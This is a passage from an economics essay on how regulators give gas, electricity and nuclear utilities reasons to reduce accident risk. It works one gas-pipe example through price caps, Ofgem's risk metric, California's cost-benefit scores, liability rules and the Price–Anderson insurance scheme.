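A price cap alone does not remove the advantage of capital, because new assets still enter the rate base at the next review. In the gas network example, suppose the firm must choose between the pipe and the surveys, the next review is three years away, and the regulator will then allow an 8 per cent return. Laying the pipe now would leave shareholders $6.8m worse off over the pipe's life. Surveys would cost them $10.7m over the three years, after which customers would pay. The firm therefore chooses the pipe, although the surveys are cheaper for society.

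Some regulators deal with this by setting one allowance for total spending, an approach described in *On the Optimal Design of TOTEX Regulation* (Sappington and Turner, 2025). The regulator estimates the firm's total cost and sets its revenue to match. It treats a fixed fraction of that total as operating cost, which customers pay at once, and the rest as capital, which they pay for over time. Those fractions stay the same until the next review, however the firm divides its spending between wages and equipment. The firm can no longer enlarge its rate base by buying more equipment, so it looks for the cheapest method. Ofgem uses this approach for electricity networks, and regulators in Germany, the Netherlands and the Australian state of Victoria have similar policies.

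The pipe in the example costs $6.65m a year. If the regulator allowed the firm that much to remove the risk, the firm would keep $2.65m a year until the next review if it ran surveys instead, and nothing if it chose the pipe. But it could keep all $6.65m by doing neither and leaving the risk in place.

Sappington and Turner argue that even a total-spending allowance often rewards new technology too little. In their model, a manager who adopts a cheaper method has to learn it and perhaps replace long-standing colleagues. The manager will adopt it only if his or her share of the extra profit outweighs this trouble. Switching from pipe to surveys is worth $11m to the firm over five years. If the saving lasted for ever, it would be worth $44m in all, and most of that would go to customers after the review. The regulator might therefore do better to let the firm keep more than 100 per cent of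 the saving at first, especially where reviews are frequent or managers' pay depends little on profit.

That advice may not carry over to safety. The model holds output constant and leaves out accidents, so every reduction in cost is a real saving. If a firm could lower its costs by neglecting inspections, a reward of more than 100 per cent would make neglect more profitable too.

### Quality that customers cannot see

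In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analysed why a fixed price can lead a firm to provide too little quality. A firm that improves its service at a fixed price gains only from the extra sales the improvement attracts, because existing customers benefit but pay no more. Suppose an improvement costs $4m a year and a million existing customers each value it at $10 a year. It is worth $10m a year to them, but if it brings no extra sales, the firm loses $4m a year by providing it.

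Customers in that case at least know what they are getting and can complain. Foreman-Peck's *The Impact of Privatisation and Liberalisation upon British Telecom* reports that public concern about BT's service peaked in 1987, three years into the cap, and that a smaller share of customers rated the service efficient than in 1983. BT was also privatised and faced its first competitor in those years, so the cap may not have been the cause. Households would not complain about missed leak surveys, because they cannot tell whether anyone has checked the main outside.

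A capped gas company with no safety rule to follow and no extra revenue for safety will therefore choose neither remedy in the example. The surveys would cost it $4m a year and the pipe $6.65m. Even if an accident wiped out the company's entire $1bn of assets, a 1-in-1,000 chance of that each year would cost shareholders an expected $1m a year, less than the surveys would.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom identified a related problem in 1991 with how people divide their effort. A worker with several tasks will spend more time on those that affect pay. If a gas company pays a supervisor a bonus for coming in under budget, and nobody can measure how carefully the supervisor checks joints, a larger bonus will draw attention away from the joints. The employer may get better work with a smaller bonus or a plain salary, and the equivalent for a regulated firm is a lower b.

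The argument depends on cost-cutting and safety competing for a firm's attention. But some work helps with both, since a company with accurate maps of its pipes can repair them more cheaply and will also hit fewer of them when digging. Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger, so only accident records can show whether firms become less safe under stronger cost incentives.

### Laffont's model of cost-cutting and prevention

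Laffont (1995), in *Regulation, Moral Hazard and Insurance of Environmental Risks*, applied this reasoning to a regulated monopoly that could cause a major accident. Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, set out the assumptions while extending the model. The firm's cost is

C = β − e

where β is the cost it would have without any effort and e is the managers' effort to reduce it. The regulator sees C but neither β nor e. It also cannot see whether the managers take care to prevent accidents. Care raises the probability of avoiding an accident from p₀ to p₁. In Laffont's version, effort on costs and effort on safety are perfect substitutes, so the harder the managers already work on costs, the more burdensome they find it to take care as well. Finally, limited liability means that the firm cannot pay more than it owns after an accident.

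Because the regulator cannot observe care, it has to make an accident costly to the firm. Let f be the amount by which the firm is worse off after an accident, and let ψ₁ and ψ₀ be the burden on managers with and without care. They take care only if

f ≥ (ψ₁ − ψ₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

The numerator is the extra burden of care, which grows as the managers put more effort into cutting costs. The denominator is how much care improves the odds. When that improvement is small, f has to be very large.

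To see how large f must be, suppose the burden on managers, in millions of dollars, is ½(e + k)², where e is their effort to cut costs and k is 1 if they take care and 0 if they don't. Care adds $0.5m to their burden if e is 0, and $2.5m if e is 2. In the gas example, care would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident, so f would have to be $500m in the first case and $2.5bn in the second. A company with $1bn of assets can lose $500m. But to create a difference of $2.5bn, the regulator would have to take all the company's assets after an accident and also pay it $1.5bn for each year without one, which is absurd for a network of that size. It would do better to weaken the reward for cutting costs, so that taking care adds less to managers' burden.

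Laffont worked out the best contract for two extreme cases. If an accident is almost certain without care, the regulator can keep the cost incentives it would have chosen without the accident risk. If care barely changes the probability of an accident, the regulator should set b at zero and give up on cost reduction altogether. A network where a disaster occurs once in a thousand years is much closer to the second case.

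Hiriart and Thomas solved the cases in between, without assuming that the two kinds of effort were perfect substitutes. They conclude that a regulator can always induce both cost-cutting and care if it lets the firm earn enough extra profit. If that profit rises as managers work harder on costs, the regulator should weaken the cost incentive, as Laffont argued. If it falls, the regulator should push cost-cutting further than it would if it could observe everything. They add that if the required profit is too high, the regulator will return to Laffont's answer and stop rewarding cost reduction. This qualifies Laffont's result more than it refutes it, because customers have to pay for the extra profit.

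Both models assume that nobody can observe care directly, but safety inspectors often can. A leak survey, for example, records where the crew went, when, and what it found. Laffont's case for weaker cost incentives therefore applies best to precautions that inspectors cannot check, such as how attentively an engineer reads a pressure gauge. Hiriart and Thomas also assume that a single regulator oversees both cost and safety, and suggest that splitting the two jobs could make the conflict worse.

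### A legal duty to reduce risk

Britain regulates price and safety separately. Its main safety law requires a firm to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for its own inspectors, takes the test from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. The firm must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may refuse a precaution only if it can show that these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, it need not spend £1m to save five workers from bruised knees, but it must spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

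HSE has no formula for gross disproportion. According to its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE's nuclear inspectors start with figures from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a precaution may cost up to three times its benefit. For risks to the public, the factor is two if the risk is low and ten if it is high. By those figures, the gas company in the example could have to spend up to $12m a year if the risk to the public is low, or $60m if it is high, to remove an expected harm of $6m.

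Both the surveys and the pipe fall well within that limit. The duty requires the firm to act but generally lets it choose the method. A capped firm keeps what it saves, so it chooses the surveys, which are cheaper.

If the surveys miss some leaks and remove only 90 per cent of the risk, expected harm of $0.6m a year remains. Replacing the surveys with new pipe would remove that harm for an extra $2.65m a year, about 4.4 times the benefit. The company would have to lay the pipe if HSE applied the factor of ten, but not if it applied the factor of two. In most cases, though, inspectors compare what the firm does with recognised good practice instead of calculating costs and benefits. A firm that wants to do something different must show that it would be at least as effective. A company with a new way of finding leaks may struggle to show this until it has used the method for some years.

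The safety regulator also has to catch firms that break the rule. If inspectors discovered a cancelled survey in one year out of five, a fine of more than $20m would make the surveys worth running. That is a large fine, but the company could pay it. A regulator that punished the company only after an accident would need a penalty of more than $4bn.

The wording of a safety rule can limit a company's options for cutting costs, as the rules for Britain's iron gas mains show. HSE requires companies to replace the smallest pipes by the end of 2032. A company can look for a cheaper way to replace a pipe, but it cannot keep the pipe and monitor it more closely instead. HSE's *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2026 to 2031* is more flexible for pipes between eight and 18 inches. Each company sets a risk threshold. If a pipe is above the threshold, the company may replace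 it, refurbish it to extend its life, or keep using it if a reliable technique shows that it is in good condition.

A company under a price cap gains by setting that threshold high, so HSE requires each company to explain its method. HSE's *Review of progress of the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme* raised concerns about how the companies had ranked the larger pipes for replacement, and found that failures per kilometre of remaining iron main were rising slightly. HSE expects Ofgem's funding incentives to encourage alternatives to replacement, but according to HSE's 2025 policy, the companies had not yet proposed a suitable one.

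## Pay for measured reductions in risk

A gas company under a price cap reduces risk because the law requires it to, and gains nothing by going further. A regulator can change this by paying the company according to how much expected harm it removes, regardless of what it spends.

### A price for each dollar of harm

Let H₀ be the expected harm in a year before the firm acts, H₁ the expected harm afterwards, C the yearly cost of the measure, and v the price the regulator pays for each dollar of harm removed. The firm's profit from acting is

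v(H₀ − H₁) − C

If v is $1, this is the harm avoided less the cost of avoiding it, which is also society's net gain. The gas network has $6m a year of expected harm to remove, so its options look like this:

| Choice | Payment, $m a year | Cost, $m a year | Profit, $m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak surveys | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| New pipe | 6 | 6.65 | −0.65 |
| Both | 6 | 10.65 | −4.65 |

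The firm chooses the surveys, as society would. At an allowed return of 8 per cent, it chose the pipe.

The firm also no longer profits from padding its costs. If it gives a friendly contractor $130m for a $100m pipe, the extra $30m costs shareholders about $2m a year and brings in no revenue. Nobody has to audit the contractor's bill or know which method is cheapest. A firm that learns to run the $4m surveys for $3m keeps the $1m it saves, as it would under a price cap. Under a cap it could also save the whole $4m by cancelling the surveys, but here that would lose it $6m of revenue.

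At a price of $1, however, the public pays $6m to remove $6m of harm, and the firm collects all of the gain. If the regulator paid 70 cents instead, the surveys would still earn the firm $0.2m a year, and the public would keep the other $1.8m. But the firm would then refuse worthwhile measures that cost between 70 cents and $1 per dollar of harm removed. A better solution is to keep the price at $1 and subtract a fixed sum, say $1.5m a year, whatever the firm does. The surveys then leave the firm with $0.5m, and every further worthwhile measure still raises its profit. To set the fixed sum, though, the regulator has to guess the firm's costs, and if it sets the sum too high, the firm may run short of money.

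The regulator also has to pay on an estimate, because it cannot observe a 1-in-1,000 chance. If its engineers estimate the chance at 1 in 2,000, the payment falls to $3m and the firm rejects the surveys. If they estimate it at 1 in 500, the payment rises to $12m and the pipe becomes profitable too, though less so than the surveys. An error in the probability therefore changes how much the public pays and whether the firm acts, but it doesn't make the pipe more profitable than the surveys. An error about how well each measure works could. If the regulator estimated that the surveys removed only a tenth of a $12m risk, the firm would lose money on them and lay the pipe instead.

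### Ofgem's risk metric

Ofgem does something close to this for Britain's energy networks. Its Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM) puts a money value on the risk from ageing equipment, and part of each company's allowance depends on how much of that risk it removes. According to Ofgem's *NARM Handbook* (2025), earlier price controls relied on simpler measures such as the age and health of assets. The handbook sets out the rules for 2021–26, and the present rules build on them.

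For each asset, the company calculates

Risk of failure = probability of failure × consequence of failure

The company estimates the probability of failure from the asset's condition, which it learns mainly from inspections. The consequence is the sum of four kinds of loss: interrupted supply, death and injury, environmental damage, and the company's own costs, such as an emergency replacement. For losses without a market price, companies use recognised valuations where they can, including those in the Green Book, the British government's guide to appraising public spending. The unit is the "risk pound", written R£.

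One asset can fail in several ways, so the company has to add up several such products. Suppose an iron pipe has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a leak that costs £20,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of an explosion that costs £50m. Its risk is

(1/100 × £20,000) + (1/100,000 × £50m) = R£200 + R£500 = R£700 a year

If a new pipe would carry a risk of R£50 a year, replacing the old one brings a benefit of R£650 a year. The total risk a company has removed is the sum of the benefits from all the jobs it has done.

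Until 2026, gas distribution companies counted only one year of benefit, so a clamp that held for two years and a pipe that lasted 40 could score the same. Ofgem now applies to them the kind of long-term measure it already used for transmission companies. This measure adds up the reduction in risk for every year until the asset would next need work. If the yearly benefit stayed at R£650, the clamp would score R£1,300 and the pipe R£26,000 before any discounting.

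The target comes from the company's own business plan. Ofgem decides which of the proposed jobs to fund, and the risk those jobs would remove becomes the total the company must deliver. The company may swap one job for another. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) gives indicative targets for 2026–31, which the companies had to recalculate to match their final funding. The target for Northern Gas Networks' single network is R£3.06bn, while the target for Cadent's four networks combined is R£1.41bn. Some of that gap may come from differences in method, since Ofgem is still working with the companies on common ways of calculating risk.

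### What happens when a company misses its target

Ofgem divides the money it has allowed by the risk the company has promised to remove. If a gas distribution company receives £100m to remove R£400m, the unit cost of risk is

£100m / R£400m = £0.25 per R£1

At the end of the period, Ofgem multiplies this figure by the risk the company has actually removed. A company does not have to justify a difference from its target if it comes within 5 per cent for gas, or 2 per cent for electricity transmission. If the difference is larger, the company must justify all of it. Under the 2021–26 rules, this company's results would be as follows.

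| Risk removed, R£m | Ofgem's view of the difference | Final allowance, £m | Penalty, £m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | On target | 100 | 0 |
| 412 | Within the margin | 103 | 0 |
| 440 | Justified | 110 | 0 |
| 440 | Unjustified | 100 | 0 |
| 360 | Justified | 90 | 0 |
| 360 | Unjustified | 90 | 0.25 |

The penalty is only 2.5 per cent of the money Ofgem takes back, so most of the deterrent is the loss of the allowance. A company that skips £10m of work without good reason loses the £10m and pays a £250,000 penalty, whereas under a plain price cap it would have kept the £10m.

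The company still gains from cutting costs. If it removes the full R£400m for £90m, it shares the £10m saving with its customers. Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy, lists the company's share from April 2026 as 50 per cent in gas distribution and 39 per cent in gas transmission. The company therefore has a reason to look for the assets that offer the most risk reduction per pound.

The company has much less reason to beat its target. Ofgem pays the expected cost of the work, in this example 25p for each risk pound, rather than the value of the harm avoided. A further job that cost £4m and removed R£10m would be well worth doing, but it would add at most £2.5m to the allowance. To receive even that, a company outside the margin must show why it couldn't have foreseen the extra work and why customers are better off with it. Ofgem has some reason to be strict, since companies could otherwise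 spend money on work that customers had not agreed to fund. But this makes the original target very important, and a company that proposes a modest one will find it easier to meet.

The metric also favours some methods over others. Ofgem says that companies earn risk pounds mainly by replacing and refurbishing existing assets. Patrolling an old main without changing its condition probably earns few. In the gas network example, a metric that worked this way would push the company back towards replacing the pipe.

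Paying an average price can also reward a company for skipping expensive work. Suppose Ofgem had allowed £15m for one expensive job that would remove R£40m. If the company skipped it, it would return only £10m to customers at the average unit cost and be nearly £5m better off before cost sharing. The handbook therefore lets Ofgem pick out projects like this, assess them individually and take back what it allowed for them. Ofgem's *NARM Handbook Updates* (June 2025) dealt with the unit-cost thresholds that decide which projects qualify. Ofgem later concluded that its changes had moved too much of the assessment to the end of the period, when it would take a great deal of work. The companies complained that they could not predict the outcome.

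Some changes in measured risk have nothing to do with a company's work. If pipes corrode more slowly than expected, for example, Ofgem adjusts the target so that the company neither gains nor loses. It does the same when a company corrects a record, such as an inspection score of 15 typed as 51. If the corrections affect more than about 0.5 per cent of a company's assets, Ofgem may investigate. These adjustments help to separate effort from luck, but Ofgem must decide why each number changed.

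### The rules from April 2026

For the price controls that run from April 2026 to March 2031, Ofgem kept this general approach but changed how it adjusts the money. It considered paying only for the number of jobs completed in each category of asset, but chose a mixture of methods. Paying only by the number of jobs would have been easier to administer, but a company would have earned as much for replacing a sound pipe as for a dangerous one.

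Ofgem expects to use a formula based on the number of jobs or the amount of risk removed for projects that involve one type of asset. Projects that combine several types will get an individual engineering assessment, either at a review midway through the period or at the end. Ofgem will also compare each formula's result with what the company actually spent, and look more closely if the two are too far apart. This check protects customers from paying £10m for work that cost £2m, but it may also discourage companies from finding cheaper ways to do the work, because the payment again depends partly on cost.

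Ofgem excluded National Grid Electricity Transmission, Britain's largest transmission company and the owner of the high-voltage grid in England and Wales, from the financial part of the scheme. A risk payment needs a credible starting plan, and Ofgem had concerns about how the company chose which assets to work on first. It feared giving the company too much or too little money for essential work. Ofgem instead ties funding to specific projects, and the risk metric affects only the company's reputation.

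Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Regulatory Instructions and Guidance (RIGs) for Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM)* (2026) requires the remaining companies to report their figures by 16 October each year, with a letter from a director confirming that they are accurate. Ofgem also plans to audit a sample of assets each year, possibly using independent inspectors, to check whether companies inspect on time, record everything required and judge the condition of equipment consistently.

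### California's risk scores

California uses measured risk earlier in the process, to help decide what a utility may spend. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the state's large private energy companies, including Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Every few years, it sets each company's revenue requirement in a rate case. The CPUC (2014) added a risk filing before the rate case and spending reports after it.

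In the first filing, the utility lists its main risks, such as a wildfire or a pipeline explosion. CPUC rules require it to estimate each event's likelihood and consequences, how much each proposed measure would reduce the risk, and how that benefit compares with the cost. The commission's safety staff evaluate the filing, and the utility then builds the results into its rate case. In *California's Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022), Battis, an analyst on that staff, counts reviewing risks before the rate case among the commission's more sweeping public-safety policies of the previous decade.

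For several years the main statistic was "risk spend efficiency":

Risk spend efficiency = reduction in risk score / cost

Borden (2023), in a presentation for consumer advocates, traces it to a method that groups in the commission's proceedings had jointly proposed. A "multi-attribute value function" converted deaths, power cuts and financial losses into points on one scale. If such a scale gave the gas network's accident 60,000 points, a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of it would count as 60 points a year. The surveys would then score 15 points for each $1m of cost, and the pipe about 9.

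These scores rank the surveys ahead of the pipe, but they cannot show whether either is worth buying without a dollar value for each point. The scores also depend on how heavily the scale weights a death compared with a power cut, and few people outside the process could judge whether 60,000 points was a sensible figure.

The CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022) replaced the points with standard dollar values for safety and for the reliability of electricity and gas supplies. Utilities now calculate

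Benefit-cost ratio = value of the risk reduction / cost

The ratio for the surveys is $6m / $4m, or 1.5. The new pipe avoids $6m of expected harm a year for 40 years, which is worth $90.3m when discounted at 6 per cent. The pipe costs $100m, so its ratio is 0.90. A ratio above 1 means the measure is worth more than it costs, so only the surveys pass.

The option with the highest ratio of benefit to cost is not always the best. If the company surveyed only its most dangerous streets, it might remove $1.5m of harm for $0.5m. The ratio would be 3, twice that of the full survey, but the net gain would be $1m a year instead of $2m. The regulator should assess the extra streets separately. They add $4.5m of benefit for $3.5m of cost, a ratio of about 1.3, so they are worth including. Ranking by ratio works better when the budget is fixed and the utility has many small projects to choose from.

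The larger difference from Ofgem's scheme is that the ratio helps the commission decide which spending to approve but does not determine what the utility earns. The utility recovers approved costs under ordinary cost-of-service regulation, so at an allowed return of 8 per cent it would still prefer the pipe. It would also have a reason to argue that the chance of an accident was 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 1,000, because that alone would raise the pipe's ratio to 1.

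The CPUC can make the test stricter by refusing to fund projects that fail it. Energy Central (2025), a trade publication, reports that the CPUC limited one programme of burying power lines to projects with a ratio of at least 1. In a newer proceeding, the CPUC plans to improve the ratio, give its staff more time to evaluate filings, and consider how much risk the public should tolerate.

### Comparing the money granted with the money spent

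After the rate case, each California utility files a yearly Risk Spending Accountability Report. The CPUC (2025) staff review of PG&E's 2024 report covered the cost the rate case implied for each activity, what PG&E spent, and how much work it did. If a utility received money to inspect 1,000 miles of pipe and inspected 600, the report should show the shortfall.

Differences can be large in either direction. Borden (2023), in testimony for The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, calculated that PG&E had spent 171 per cent more than the authorised amount on routine tree-trimming near its power lines. PG&E had recorded the costs in special accounts, which allowed it to ask later to recover them from customers. The Public Advocates Office (Cal Advocates), the state office that represents utility customers, raised concerns about PG&E's 2023 report and listed what it considered the ten largest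 cases of unaccounted-for money, of unfinished work and of work beyond the plan.

A report doesn't return money to customers by itself. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) argues that the commission does not regularly audit whether utilities spent approved money as authorised, although the law requires such checks. Ava, a public agency that supplies electricity over PG&E's wires, has an interest in lower PG&E charges, but its warning that customers may pay for the same work more than once without audits is plausible.

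These reports also track spending on planned work, whereas Ofgem's metric tracks the risk removed. A utility that spends its whole budget on the planned work will look compliant even if the work removes little risk. One that finds a cheaper way to remove the same risk will appear to have underspent and will have to explain why.

### Who supports the approach and what a regulator needs

Both network companies and consumer representatives have supported using measured risk. Ofgem reports that network companies have consistently backed a risk-based approach, though they objected to how it planned to adjust their funding. In California, consumer representatives pressed for a measure of risk reduction per dollar because they could use it to challenge expensive projects. In PreventionWeb's *CPUC Commissioner*, a commissioner similarly argued that utilities should use data instead of expert opinion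 where they can, and publish comparisons of how efficiently different measures reduce risk. The clearest dissent in Ofgem's consultation came from a group of energy suppliers, who accepted the principle but thought the metric had become too complicated and wanted to return to simple targets for each category of asset.

A regulator that pays for risk reduction needs a common unit of harm. Ofgem and the CPUC both chose money, which lets them compare a prevented death with a prevented power cut, and either with the cost of prevention. The values they assign can decide whether a safety measure is worth funding. If the regulator valued the gas network's accident at $3bn instead of $6bn, the surveys would remove $3m of harm for $4m and would no longer be worth running.

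It also needs data on failures, which are much better for small failures than for disasters. Among 1,000 iron pipes like the one with a risk of R£700 a year, about ten will leak each year, so the regulator can check the company's estimate of leaks within a few years. An explosion would happen among them only about once a century. But explosions account for R£500 of each pipe's R£700, so most of the payment would depend on an estimate that the regulator can hardly check against experience. A company can exploit that uncertainty, and the regulator may not be able to prove that it has.

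Finally, the regulator needs the power to take money back, and must use it long after the company has been paid. In May 2026, Ofgem consulted on how it would judge what the companies had delivered since April 2021, in its *Proposed Guidance for the NARM RIIO-2 Close-out Methodology*. The companies' final reports are due by 31 October 2026, according to Ofgem's *Proposed closeout methodology for Network Asset Risk Metric and RIGs*. A company that skipped a job in the first year will have held the money for about five years before Ofgem begins to recover it.

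## Make the firm bear the loss

A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has as much reason to reduce risk as one that earns $1 for each dollar of expected harm it removes. But neither a regulator nor a court has to estimate the risk. After an accident, the court has to establish only who was harmed, how much, and whether the firm was responsible.

### What full liability would achieve

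In the gas network example, full liability would cost the firm an expected $6m a year. It would therefore choose the surveys and gain $2m a year, as it did when a regulator paid for measured risk reduction, but the public would pay nothing for the reduction. The firm would have no reason to exaggerate the danger, because what it pays depends on actual accidents. It could also act on whatever its engineers know about the joints.

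Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. A court applying the negligence rule would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have spent $4m a year on surveys, and the answer depends on the same 1-in-1,000 chance that a regulator struggles to estimate. Strict liability avoids that question. A fine for every accident would affect the firm's decisions in the same way, but the money would go to the state instead of the victims.

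The firm's payment has to match the harm from the accident. If courts undervalued that harm, as a regulator might, the firm could again decide that the surveys aren't worth running.

### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

The main difficulty is that the firm may be unable to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. The gas company owns $1bn, so it counts only $1m of the $6m expected harm and does nothing, as it did under a price cap with no safety rule. It would run the surveys only if it owned more than $4bn. With $1bn, it will take a precaution against this accident only if doing so reduces expected harm by at least six times the cost.

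Limited liability also affects what a firm chooses to build. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100m of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility could lose no more than its assets.

Shavell found that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing. Suppose the gas company had assets of $4.2bn and the surveys removed 90 per cent of the risk. Under strict liability, the surveys would cut its expected payments from $4.2m a year to $0.42m. That saving of $3.78m is less than the surveys cost, so the company would skip them. Under a negligence rule that treated surveys as reasonable care, they would save the full $4.2m, and the company would run them. With assets of only $1bn, it would skip them under either rule.

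*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money instead of effort. Strict liability then produces more care, because victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety, which lowers the firm's real cost of care a little. Shavell later noted that this effect matters less when an accident is unlikely, so it would barely change the gas company's decision.

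Liability still works for small accidents. If a leak ruins a $20,000 kitchen, the company can pay the whole bill, so it has a strong reason to prevent the next one. The incentive fails for disasters, which account for all of the risk in the gas example.

### Compulsory insurance

A company with $1bn of assets will not choose to insure against a $6bn loss. If the loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, a policy priced at the expected loss would cost $6m a year, and $5m of that would cover damage the company would otherwise leave to its victims. A legislature that wants the whole loss covered therefore has to make insurance compulsory.

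Suppose the insurer can tell whether the company runs leak surveys. Leaving aside the insurer's running costs, it charges $6m a year without the surveys and nothing with them, because they remove the whole risk. Spending $4m on surveys now saves the company $6m, so it runs them.

If the insurer cannot tell, it has to charge $6m either way. The surveys then save the company nothing, and because the policy covers the entire loss, the company no longer has even its own $1bn at stake. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200m that must carry a $1bn policy. Without insurance, the utility might pay for extra inspections and better training to protect its $200m, but with the policy it might not.

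Liability was attractive because nobody needed to measure safety. Compulsory insurance makes measurement necessary again, but the insurer does it. That may be an improvement, since an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money, but only if the insurer can pay $6bn. Otherwise it has the same reason as the gas company to ignore the worst accidents.

A law could instead require the company to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared this rule with compulsory insurance. Insurance does better when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, because the premium then gives even a poor firm a reason to be careful. When insurers cannot observe this, a minimum-asset rule may be better, since it does not weaken the incentives of the firms that meet it. But it excludes some firms whose activity is worth more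 than the harm they are likely to cause.

The rule would be expensive for a gas network. The company would need more than $3bn of extra assets before it would choose the surveys. If holding those assets cost 0.1 per cent a year more than they earned, the cost would be $3m, more than the $2m society gains from the surveys. A town also cannot easily exclude its only gas company.

### Liability for owners and lenders, and safety rules

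Legislators can also extend liability to someone richer than the firm. Shavell argued in 1986 that this reduces risk to the extent that the newly liable party has its own assets at stake and can control what the firm does. A parent company with $10bn would meet both conditions, and if it had to pay for the whole accident, it would tell its gas subsidiary to run the surveys. Thousands of small shareholders would not meet the second condition, because they could not supervise a survey crew.

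A lender falls somewhere in between. A liable lender is in effect an insurer, though it probably knows less about gas pipes than other insurers do. Suppose a bank has lent the network $500m and the law makes the bank pay the $5bn that the network cannot. The bank expects to lose an extra $5m a year, so it adds one percentage point to the interest rate. If the bank offers to remove that point in return for surveys, and can check that they are done, the network spends $4m on surveys and saves $5m in interest and $1m of its own expected loss. If the bank cannot check, the network pays the higher rate whatever it does. Paying that rate also leaves the network with less to lose in an accident, a point made in earlier work that Shavell cites.

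Safety rules deal with the problem more directly. If the company must run surveys before it may operate, its lack of assets no longer matters to that decision. Shavell cautions that a rule is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and that a firm that only has to obey rules does not pay for the harm that remains. Because each remedy is imperfect, Shavell suggested that combining them would probably work best. Inspectors could require the surveys, and liability would give the company a reason to take care over things the inspectors cannot see, though that reason would be much weaker for an explosion that destroys a district than for a leak that damages a kitchen.

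### The Price–Anderson Act

American nuclear plants are subject to compulsory insurance, shared liability and safety rules. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 requires their owners to arrange money for accident victims and limits how much the industry can be made to pay. Congress wanted to protect the public and to persuade private companies to build reactors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, describes the cover in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each site carries $500m of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158m per reactor, or about $15bn in total. If that is not enough, each owner can owe another 5 per cent. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the industry's maximum liability,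 including the site's own policy, at about $16.3bn. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide more. It has extended the Act to the end of 2065.

For the most serious accidents, owners also give up most of the usual legal defences, which in practice makes them strictly liable. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC, claimants would have to show only that radioactive material from the plant had caused their injury or damage, not that anyone was at fault.

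The shared charge gives an individual owner little reason to be careful. Suppose every reactor had the same 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $6bn accident as the gas network. (The NRC's estimate for a reactor meltdown in the 1980s was about a third of that.) After the site's $500m policy had paid out, $5.5bn would remain, or about $58m for each of the 95 reactors, and the owner of the wrecked reactor would pay no more than anyone else. On average, a reactor's owner would pay $58,000 a year for accidents at its own reactor and $5.4m for accidents at the other 94. Making its own plant perfectly safe would save it only about 1 per cent of the total.

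Owners have a reason to watch one another, since an accident at the worst-run plant could cost each of them $158m per reactor. In December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade their plants. The prospect of tougher regulation and public hostility to nuclear power probably motivated them more than the charge, which was then only $5m per reactor.

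The cap is a further weakness. In the policy magazine Regulation (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes called it a subsidy because owners do not have to insure against the full damage they could cause. The worst accidents could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so the cap gives an owner less reason to prevent them than full liability would. Heyes accepted that an owner would still lose a great deal if an accident damaged its own plant, but he thought the cap left the NRC to stop companies from skimping on safety.

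Nobody knows how large the subsidy is. One estimate put it as high as $33m per reactor per year, and a correction that Heyes co-wrote cut that to about a tenth. Heyes later described both figures as unreliable. The method estimated the cost of full insurance from the premiums owners already paid, which assumed that insurers knew the true risk. Heyes thought they knew no more than anyone else, and called this "symmetric ignorance".

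### How insurers take account of safety

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the $500m site policies. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.1m for a site with one reactor. As Arceneaux and colleagues explain, insurers have no useful record of major losses, so they rely on judgement. Anyone insuring AI developers would start with the same problem. A reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most. Insurers then add a credit or a charge for its operating record, including radioactive releases and regulatory performance. An owner can improve that record, but charging more for a location near a city doesn't make an existing plant safer.

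Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, reported that good safety performance could at the time lower a plant's premium by up to 20 per cent and poor performance could raise it by up to 30 per cent. With an average premium of $800,000, the best and worst plants' premiums would have differed by $400,000 a year. A saving of that size is worth having, but it would not by itself pay for safety equipment costing many millions of dollars. They also calculated that the premiums implied a chance of a serious accident at least 30 times the NRC's estimate. They concluded that either the insurance was very expensive to run or the insurers thought reactors were more dangerous than the NRC did.

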